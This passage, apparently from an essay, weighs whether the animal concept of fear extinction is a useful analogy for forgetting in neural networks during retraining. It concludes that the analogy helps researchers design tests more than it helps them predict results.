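Trials and gradient steps are not comparable units, but the length of each experiment can be expressed as a multiple of the time suppression took. The animals had only about four times as many trials as it took for their fear to disappear. The representations in Luo and colleagues' networks began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more steps than suppression took, so a test at four times the suppression time would also have found them intact. The animal result therefore does not show that extinguished fear would survive equally prolonged extinction.

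Evidence from repeated extinction is also limited. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures*, pigeons went through an extinction task over many sessions. Renewal appeared and disappeared in individual birds but declined overall. The original learning may have weakened, or the birds may have learned when to expect no reward, since repeating the task gave them a chance to learn its pattern. Fine-tuning on a single narrow dataset doesn't teach a model when the old data will return.

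### Whether to keep the analogy

The best case for keeping the analogy starts with the fact that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is gradient descent in a linear network, so any effect that follows from the rule, including some renewal, must also occur in that network. Animal research also provides ways to look for learning that an accuracy test would miss, such as changing the setting or measuring relearning. Some activity outlasts retraining in both monkeys and Shahbazi and colleagues' networks, which suggests that some similarities go beyond behaviour.

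The best argument against calling forgetting in networks "extinction" is that the same rule cannot explain spontaneous recovery, or strong renewal after nearly complete transfer. These effects are among the main reasons for thinking that extinction leaves the original learning in place. The reinforcement-learning agents showed strong renewal only with replay, and a stored network shows no spontaneous recovery. The term can therefore suggest that the old learning is protected when nothing in the training protects it.

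The analogy with extinction helps researchers design tests more than it helps them predict the results. It gives them a reason to try an old prompt format on a retrained model, alongside a control model that never learned the material. But it doesn't justify expecting the old answer to return with time alone, or to remain recoverable after another million training steps.
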